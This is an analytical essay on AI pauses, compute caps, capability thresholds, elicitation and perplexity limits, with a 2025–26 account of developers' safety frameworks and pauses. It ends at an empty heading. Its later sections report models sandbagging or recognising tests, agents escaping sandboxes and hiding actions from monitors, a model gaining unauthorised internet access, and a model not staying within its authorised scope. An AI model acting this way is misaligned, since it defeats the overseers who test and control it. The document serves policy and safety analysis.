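If better methods triple the effective compute that a fixed cap allows each year, a regulator could offset the gain by cutting the cap to a third of its previous level every 1 January. A company that finished a run at the old cap on 31 December would then have a model with three times the effective compute of any that its rivals could start the next day, and they would need another year of progress to match it. The company would keep its model after the cut, much as drained land in North Carolina stayed drained after the wetland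 rules changed. Companies that expect a cut therefore have a reason to train as large a model as they can beforehand.

Smaller, more frequent cuts would weaken this incentive. Cutting the limit by about 9 per cent a month produces the same threefold reduction over a year, but a company that narrowly missed a deadline would face a limit only about 9 per cent lower. The rule would also have to specify which month's limit applies to a run that lasts four months. If it is the limit on the starting date, companies have a reason to start before they are ready.

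### What a cap leaves out

A developer that reaches the cap can still improve its products with inputs the cap doesn't count. The most important may be inference compute, the computing used to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* lists several ways to get frontier performance from a model trained below 10^25 FLOP by using more inference compute. A developer can have the model reason at length, attempt a problem many times, or use software tools, and it can combine the answers of several models. The paper describes greater use of inference compute as the main source of new capability at the frontier today.

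For example, a model that solves a programming problem on 20 per cent of its attempts has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If an automatic test can pick out the working program, the user gets nearly the performance of a much better model at ten times the running cost. The method is less useful when answers are hard to check, and it fails if the model makes the same mistake every time.

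Inference compute has two opposite effects on the race to the cap. A company that arrives second can make up some of the difference by using more inference compute, which makes arriving first less valuable. But companies can also use more inference compute on the models they trained before the cap, and can use the outputs of those models to train smaller ones. If a student model's total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, owning a large older model becomes a lasting advantage. Developers would then have one more reason to finish a large run before the cap began.

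Some developers could also find ways to keep part of their training out of the count.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's total computing power that goes into research on making models more capable, instead of limiting the size of a single training run. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, the share used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

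A limit like this covers experiments as well as final training runs, and it sets no level that companies could race to reach. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. Under a fixed percentage, a company that doubles its chips may use twice as much compute for capabilities research.

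### Chips that pile up during a halt

A halt on training doesn't stop anyone from buying chips. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of AI companies, cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those agreements run for years, so much of the capacity would presumably still arrive if a halt began tomorrow. Most of it could serve customers during the halt, but companies could use the same chips to train new models as soon as the halt ended.

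Many people fear a sudden jump in capabilities when a halt ends, because companies could stockpile compute during it. Suppose the industry's hardware doubles every year during a five-year halt. At the end, companies have 32 times as much hardware. If research has also continued and tripled efficiency each year, effective compute has grown 7,776-fold. Without a halt, developers would have scaled up by that amount over five years, learning something from each model's failures. After the halt, a company could try to make the whole increase in a single training run, and its safety measures would have to work on a model far beyond any it had tested.

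The size of the jump would depend on how much companies kept buying and how much they kept learning. Companies buy some of today's chips in anticipation of future models, so a long halt would probably reduce their spending. A reader commenting on AI Impacts, a research blog, pointed out that many technologies would build up no such surplus because their progress is limited by research. AI might be an exception if its progress is limited by computing, which would keep getting cheaper even if developers were not allowed to train.

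Research can continue while a large training run is delayed. When Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027, it continued smaller experiments. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Dario Amodei expected this work to recover some, but not all, of the lost time.

If firms expect to restart, they can also compete for chips during the halt. For example, a common halt might begin with company A at 100 points and company B at 90. If B buys enough chips to gain ten points a month after the restart, while A still gains five, B catches up in two months. A's lead at the threshold is then worth little, so A has less reason to rush there. Firms instead have an incentive to stockpile chips, which is safer during the halt but makes the restart more dangerous.

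Growing stocks of computing power also weaken an agreement while everyone is complying with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. It argues that such an agreement lasts only while each country still has time to respond to the other's secret advance. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can get ahead of the frozen frontier sooner, even if neither side starts with an advantage.

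In the earlier example, a secret project needs 18 months to reach a decisive capability, and rivals can detect it in six. Suppose those times hold when the pause begins, the project always has the same fraction of the country's computing power, and that power doubles every year. After one year, the project would need only nine months, and after about 19 months it would need less time than detection takes. A five-year pause would therefore include more than three years in which a secret project could succeed before rivals detected it, unless the parties limited the growth of their computing power or became much faster at detecting a breach.

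### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" to limit the stockpile of AI chips that can train frontier models. Manufacturers would stop making these chips and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years. Both the United States and China would have to take part.

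Training a model requires chips to repeatedly calculate and apply changes to its parameters, while inference uses the finished parameters as they are. A manufacturer can therefore make inference chips that omit or restrict operations needed for training. It can even build the parameters of one approved model permanently into the circuits, so that the chip runs that model very fast and can't practically train another. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (also published in English in Mint) that such chips already exist. Few companies want them because a new frontier model soon makes the old one obsolete, but a pause in new models would remove that drawback.

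The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. A single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Fithian told Nautilus that China had come closest to building its own complete supply chain but still needed parts from abroad. So a few governments could control new production without tracking every training run.

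Older chips are harder to control. Companies would keep using training-capable chips under supervision until enough inference-only chips were available, and would then phase out the older ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Fithian expects authorities to find most of these chips through sales and tax records. In Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues concede that the pause might not last without a sufficiently complete count of existing chips. They also warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

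During a slow phase-out, better algorithms could add effective training capacity faster than withdrawing old chips removes it. If owners withdrew a fifth of their remaining old chips every year while training efficiency tripled, total effective capacity would still grow 2.4-fold each year. To keep it from growing, they would have to withdraw two thirds of the remaining chips every year. At the same rate of progress, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years, which would be much easier to hide. Eichengreen and colleagues make the length of the pause depend on how fast training efficiency improves. It would probably improve more slowly when few people could run large experiments, though nobody knows by how much.

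Companies that saw such a pause coming might buy more training-capable chips if they thought it could collapse. Suppose a chip costs 10 units and will earn 8 by serving customers before its owner has to give it up. A company certain that the pause will happen and last won't buy the chip. Now suppose the chip would be worth an extra 30 if the pause collapsed, because manufacturers had stopped making more. The company then expects to gain from buying if it thinks the chance of collapse is above 2 in 30, or about 7 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance, it would pay up to 14 for the chip.

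Doubts about the pause would therefore lead to a larger stock of chips, which would make the pause more fragile. Governments could also buy chips for strategic reasons, since a country that began the pause with more training-capable chips could break out faster if the agreement failed. These purchases would also make enforcement harder. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold and shipped.

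The strength of this incentive would depend on the terms of the phase-out. If governments bought the old chips back at their full purchase price, the company in the example would earn 8 and recover its 10, so it would buy even if it were certain the pause would last. If cheap inference-only chips arrived quickly, an older chip might earn only 5 before its withdrawal, and the company would buy it only if it thought the chance of the pause collapsing was above 17 per cent. A rule that withdrew the most recently bought chips first would reduce the incentive further, because chips bought in the rush would have the least time to earn anything.

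A sudden announcement might change who owned the chips more than how many there were, because the specialised supply chain could hardly expand within a few months. Prices would rise, and the richest companies would get a larger share. Years of negotiation would be more dangerous, because manufacturers would have time to add capacity and buyers would know what that capacity was for.

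## Capability thresholds and who does the measuring

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, regardless of how it was trained, so unlike a compute cap, it doesn't loosen as training methods improve. But in 2026, the company that measures a model's capabilities is usually the same one that would have to halt development if the model crossed the threshold.

### From a threat to a decision

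A capability threshold starts with a description of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reproduces an example from Meta, in which an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta then names an ability that would make this possible, which is reliably solving complex hacking exercises at a professional's level. Testers can set such exercises and count how many the model solves. Somebody at the company has to judge whether the score amounts to "reliably" and "professional". If it does, the company adds safeguards, holds the model back or stops development.

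Exercise scores only loosely predict harm. A model may do well in exercises but fail against a network that people are defending, or it may fail the exercises but still greatly help a skilled criminal. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied also define their thresholds in words such as "meaningful uplift" rather than numbers, so whoever reads the result has to decide whether a model that solves 70 per cent of the exercises meets that description.

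OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to Stelling and colleagues, the self-improvement threshold is crossed when a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

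### Staying under the line without lying

A company that tests its own models can affect the results while reporting every score truthfully. The easiest way is through elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance. Testers can improve the instructions, add software tools, train the model further for the task or give it more attempts, and they decide how long it may work. According to Winsome Marketing, a marketing company's website, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that performance on at least one evaluation was still rising after 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A company that ended such a test at one million tokens would report a correct score without having measured the model's limit.

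In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 100 and a dangerous model's true level is 105. Scores vary randomly around the level that testers elicit, with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds fall within five points of it. With full elicitation, the model scores below the threshold only 16 per cent of the time. If elicitation falls 10 points short, scores centre on 95 and the model scores below the threshold 84 per cent of the time.

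A regulator that suspected weak elicitation could lower the trigger to 90. The table shows how this affects the dangerous model and a safe model with a true level of 95.

| Elicitation | Trigger | Chance that the model at 105 continues | Chance that the rule stops the model at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 points too weak | 100 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 10 points too weak | 90 | 16% | 16% |
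| Full | 90 | 0.1% | 84% |

If every company's elicitation were exactly 10 points too weak, the lower trigger would restore the original rule. But as the last row shows, a company that tests thoroughly now has to stop most of its safe models at 95, while a company that tests carelessly can usually continue with models just as capable. The lower trigger therefore gives thorough companies a reason to test less thoroughly. To avoid this, the regulator would have to check each company's elicitation instead of assuming an average.

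Repeating a test can have a similar effect. The dangerous model has a 16 per cent chance of passing one fully elicited test, but a 50 per cent chance of passing at least one of four independent tests. If the company can choose which of the four results best represents the model, it could wrongly clear the dangerous model half the time, even when choosing in good faith. Using the highest score would nearly always catch the dangerous model, but it would also stop the safe one half the time.

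The date of the test matters as well. Company A from the earlier example gains five points a month, so if its model passed at 97, a successor would score 112 after three months and 127 after six. When Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, Naver planned to test every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, and Microsoft at least every six months. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on this point because they had not committed to a regular schedule.

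Whether a company wants a low score depends on the type of halt. Under a lone halt, a company that crosses the threshold loses ground to its rivals, so it benefits from weak elicitation. Under a common halt, the leader may want a high score, because the first crossing stops everyone and preserves its lead. If better elicitation added ten points to the score, the crossing would come two months earlier at A's pace. Improving elicitation would be a far safer way to hurry than skipping precautions, though a rival with a stake in continuing would surely dispute the score.

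### What the tests could show in 2026

Tests also become unreliable at the top of their range. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks could have been used to check whether a model had crossed a halting threshold of 10 hours, but nobody could have shown whether a model had crossed one of 40 hours until new tasks existed.

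Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are in an evaluation or in training. A model with this awareness could behave better than usual or perform worse than it can, the latter of which researchers call sandbagging. If the model in the illustration held back 10 points, it would pass as often as under weak elicitation, but its developer would not know why and could not correct the result just by putting more effort into the usual elicitation methods.

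Companies have begun to report this kind of uncertainty in their verdicts. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity level. How much such a verdict matters depends on where a rule places the burden of proof. The same test, with full elicitation, illustrates this if a claim needs 95 per cent confidence.

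| Rule | Score at which development stops | Chance that the model at 105 continues | Chance that the rule stops the model at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if the test shows a level above 100 | 108.2 | 74% | 0.4% |
| Stop if the score is 100 or more | 100 | 16% | 16% |
| Stop unless the test rules out 100 | 91.8 | 0.4% | 74% |

The burden of proof also changes what a company gains from a better test. A company that had to rule out a crossing would gain from investing in accuracy. If the test's standard deviation fell from 5 to 2, it could continue development up to a score of 96.7 instead of 91.8. A company that only had to stop after proof of a crossing would gain from an imprecise test. Ruling out a crossing is the strictest rule, but it still depends on honest effort in elicitation. If weak elicitation lowers the score by 10 points, the dangerous model's chance of continuing under that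 rule rises from 0.4 to 26 per cent.

### What the companies had committed to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the industry's best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

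One criterion is whether a company has a clear policy to pause development when it can't achieve the safeguards that a threshold requires. The highest score was 50 per cent, which four companies received and which indicates a structured approach with important gaps.

| Company | Commitment | Weakness that Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt further development at critical thresholds | Doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use |
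| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording on deployment |
| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" the threat |
| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system | Optional, and only for "material and unjustifiable" risks |

The other eight, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, scored 25 per cent or less. But ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for defining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. Most companies had therefore established who would make the decision, but not what result would require that person to stop.

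Scores for measurement were uneven. For explaining how it draws out a model's abilities, OpenAI got 90 per cent, Anthropic and Microsoft got 75, and five companies got zero. Only Anthropic, at 50 per cent, and OpenAI, at 25, scored noticeably for letting outsiders repeat their evaluations, and both decide for themselves whether to allow it. All twelve companies scored zero on a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

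Some of the frameworks also allow weaker safeguards once a rival has reached a dangerous capability. Anthropic's allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. OpenAI's had a similar clause, and Meta's condition that a model must "uniquely enable" a threat may have the same effect. Under such clauses, the first company to cross a threshold must meet all of its requirements, but the next may not have to, which gives companies a reason to let somebody else cross first. One careless developer could also release several careful ones from their commitments.

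These ratings measure companies' written policies, and companies may do more or less than they wrote down. They can also change their thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose cyber results exceeded the draft's thresholds. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its policy, and the February 2026 replacement moved away from promises to pause unilaterally.

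### A measure with no task in it

Pachocki's essay proposes a yardstick that avoids many of the problems with tasks. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

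Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity, which is lower for better models, is 0.77. Its perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.15, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is a model as it stands after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. The middle column of the table converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

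| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

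Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

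Perplexity is in some ways harder to influence than a task score. Testers read off the probabilities the model assigns to the text, so they don't need clever instructions or tools, and they can't give the model too few attempts. The text can run to millions of tokens, so random error can be small. Developers also already use perplexity to guide their own research, so an inspector could compare the reported figure with the one that engineers worked from.

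A common test text would discourage the usual form of cheating on leaderboards, which is training on the test. Under a limit, this would make a company's model look more capable and bring the company closer to having to stop. The company would instead be tempted to leave similar text out of pretraining and add it at a later stage.

A developer could also keep a model clear of a log-perplexity limit by changing how it splits text into tokens. Two models can predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with log-probabilities that add up to −200 for each, and still get different scores. If the first model's tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, produces 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second's produces 200, its log-perplexity is 1.00. The first model would have crossed a limit of 0.85, while the second would be well clear of it. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares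 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte instead. Both models would then score 0.29.

Companies can compare their models when they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and reported a score of 0.819, which was possible because the model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. That text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so outsiders cannot verify the published scores without the company's help. A shared limit would need test text kept by an independent body, and probably several kinds of it, since a model can be good at predicting code and mediocre at biology.

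### What perplexity misses

The largest gap in perplexity as a measure of capability is everything that happens after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that the technique's first promising results, in mid-2023, convinced him he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime.

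Thezvi sees little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. The small difference could partly be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer during that time. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, later models would look weaker than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned the shape of the graph, and OpenAI admits that the test text is small.

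A perplexity limit would thus push developers towards post-training, much as a compute cap pushes them towards inference compute. Engineers can track a model's prediction error throughout pretraining, so a company could stop pretraining just before the limit and put all its remaining effort into training the model to reason and use tools. This is why Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity, but most of those are task scores, which have all the problems of elicitation.

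Perplexity also has a floor above zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would remove more than a third of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only a sixth if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would become more dangerous to cross as the scores fell.

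Testers also can't tell from a perplexity score which abilities a model has. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance what would appear at each level, and that he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. Perplexity is therefore a poor trigger for a specific threat such as a biological weapon. It is more useful as a warning that a model has reached a level where testers should expect surprises.

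Publishing the scores affects the race. Pachocki acknowledges that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the race models, such openness is most dangerous when luck matters little. Pretraining probably depends less on luck than most research does, since more computing power usually lowers the score. Two companies that saw each other just short of a published limit might therefore speed up if passing it first were valuable.

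### Monitorability as the way past the limit

OpenAI turned the essay into a company position on 30 November 2026, hours after Dario Amodei published his outline for legislation. In a post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the company proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Perplexity would be one of the measures used to define the thresholds, "alongside other evaluations". The test for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) connects the choice of measure to Pachocki's essay.

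This design needs two measurements, and a developer benefits if capability measures low and monitorability measures high. Lazy testing makes both results more likely. Suppose, as another invented example, that monitors must catch 99 per cent of the misbehaviour that testers plant, and that they catch 99.5 per cent of crude cases but only 80 per cent of subtle ones. A company that plants only crude cases passes. With the same model and monitors, it fails if half the cases are subtle, because the monitors then catch just under 90 per cent overall.

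It is still sensible to ask about monitorability first. OpenAI's reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and a developer that can't follow what its model does can't trust its other tests much. Pachocki mentions, as one milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Those monitors depend on the written steps reflecting what the model is actually doing, so a replacement would have to work when the steps don't reflect it.

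OpenAI gave no level for the rule's first threshold and named nobody to do the measuring. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI also left open how to enforce the limits and what governments would do. The company had been more definite about the inspector in 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* called for an international authority that could inspect and audit projects above some threshold of capability or computing power.

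The condition for restarting development could matter as much as the capability level that halts it. If each company may continue as soon as it demonstrates its own safeguards, companies will compete to do so first. They would put some of that effort into better monitoring, which is useful, and some into making the demonstration easier to pass. If the whole industry must wait until the science of monitoring reaches a milestone, as Pachocki's wording suggests, no company gains a head start by solving the problem, but each has a reason to let the others pay for the research.

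## What developers did at their own thresholds in 2025 and 2026

A company's safety framework can halt only that company's work, so the two-firm model predicts that companies will weaken their frameworks in advance, avoid measuring their AI models, or shorten or ignore a halt once they reach the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their promises in 2025 and 2026, but both also stopped work that no law required them to stop.

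### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. A model that reaches the framework's High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

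An adjustment clause in the same document lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described this as "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

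The clause limits what OpenAI can lose by binding itself, which may make the rest of the promise easier to keep. But it compares OpenAI's level of protection with the careless rival's instead of with OpenAI's original standard. If the framework required a protection level of 90 on some scale and the rival provided 30, the comparison alone would let OpenAI drop to 31.

The main constraint would then be the limit on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. Suppose the careless rival creates a 10 per cent yearly chance of disaster, and every other developer that relaxes its safeguards adds one percentage point. Each could reasonably call its own contribution small, but five of them would raise the total to 15 per cent.

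There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause. It would have to disclose any adjustment publicly, and its announcements about GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 don't mention one.

### A promise to pause when ahead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, narrowed the company's promise to pause training if it couldn't provide the necessary safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

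A developer with a larger lead can pause for longer before a rival catches up. In the earlier example, company A could stop for two months before company B drew level if it led by ten points, but for only 12 days if it led by two. The new policy therefore keeps the promise to pause where pausing would least harm Anthropic's competitive position, and drops it where rivals are close together. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, developers also give up the most safety when they are close together.

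There is a reasonable case for the change. If a company in second place pauses, the leader keeps advancing the frontier, so the pause may achieve little beyond removing one of the more careful competitors. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep also does little good. But if every developer reasoned this way, only a company with a clear lead would ever pause, and a close race might have no clear leader.

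### Astra reaches the line

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from evaluations of Astra that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Astra had played no part in the break-in.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

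On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. These included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model's weights. Work that already met the controls could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

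Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed additional pauses. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, the company had paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems.

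The capability threshold explains only part of this slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. The company kept the largest run paused for longer while it raised the safety and security requirements for the training environment. It restarted that run on 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement about Astra, but some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

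OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also introduced much wider monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. If the new system raises an alarm of the highest priority and staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

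### Declaring the model Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and, separately, gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

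OpenAI could have tried to avoid the label by arguing that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" critical systems. It didn't, which counts against the prediction that developers will avoid an unfavourable measurement.

But by then the label had little effect on OpenAI. The large run had restarted four days earlier, and in the same announcement the company judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. According to AFP, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would restrict the strongest cyber capabilities, which went first to a small group of testers. The company planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems.

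OpenAI gave up more with its decision of 7 August, because it slowed Astra in response to an uncertain result. It took on the burden of proof described in the last section, acting because its tests couldn't rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI could also decide when to resume development, because its framework required a halt only until the company had specified safeguards of a Critical standard. It could write the restart rule and judge for itself whether it had met it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still planning the revision on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the announcement of 1 September didn't mention a new version. OpenAI therefore already had a Critical model while it was still working out its approach to such models.

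OpenAI did publish evidence for its decision. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the tests and the standard for passing.

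Anthropic slowed some of its work in the same period. It said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Clubic's *Gemini 4* (2026) described the two companies as advancing between pauses caused by hacking incidents.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, 23 days after restarting the large run. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, an incident that OpenAI contained. In a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It didn't announce the restart until 23 October.

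OpenAI used the pause to let teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. The company fixed the weaknesses and barred internet access during frontier training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

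METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

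OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The gap in the product line was short, since Elbadil's Arabic news report *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) compared GPT-6.2 Astra with other new models in November.

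During the September pause in training, developers kept competing for customers with models they had already trained. On 22 September, two days into the pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. On the same day, OpenAI halved the prices of its GPT-6 models Sol and Luna, according to Clubic.

### Google's run of releases

Google introduced four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. It first showed Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Only a small group of cybersecurity partners had access at first, as Mills reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026). Google released Argon globally in October, according to Newsroom America. Three more models followed in November: Carbon on the 10th, Hydrogen on the 12th and Neon on the 18th, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). The company's own announcement, Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing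 Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), confirms the date for Neon.

Google was already in a hurry before OpenAI stopped, so this may not have been an attempt to take advantage of its rivals' pauses. Its best models had fallen behind, and Clubic attributed the delay to coding results that missed internal targets. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis in August, said at a conference that he wanted to release a version as quickly as possible. The model was already in post-training, so Google had finished the longest stage of development.

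A rival's public pause didn't lead Google to hold back its own models, but the release dates don't show that Google skipped precautions. It gave cybersecurity partners early access to Argon and planned to give a cyber version of Neon only to trusted defenders at first. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* also reported the company's claim that Neon kept the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon.

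### Anthropic postpones a run

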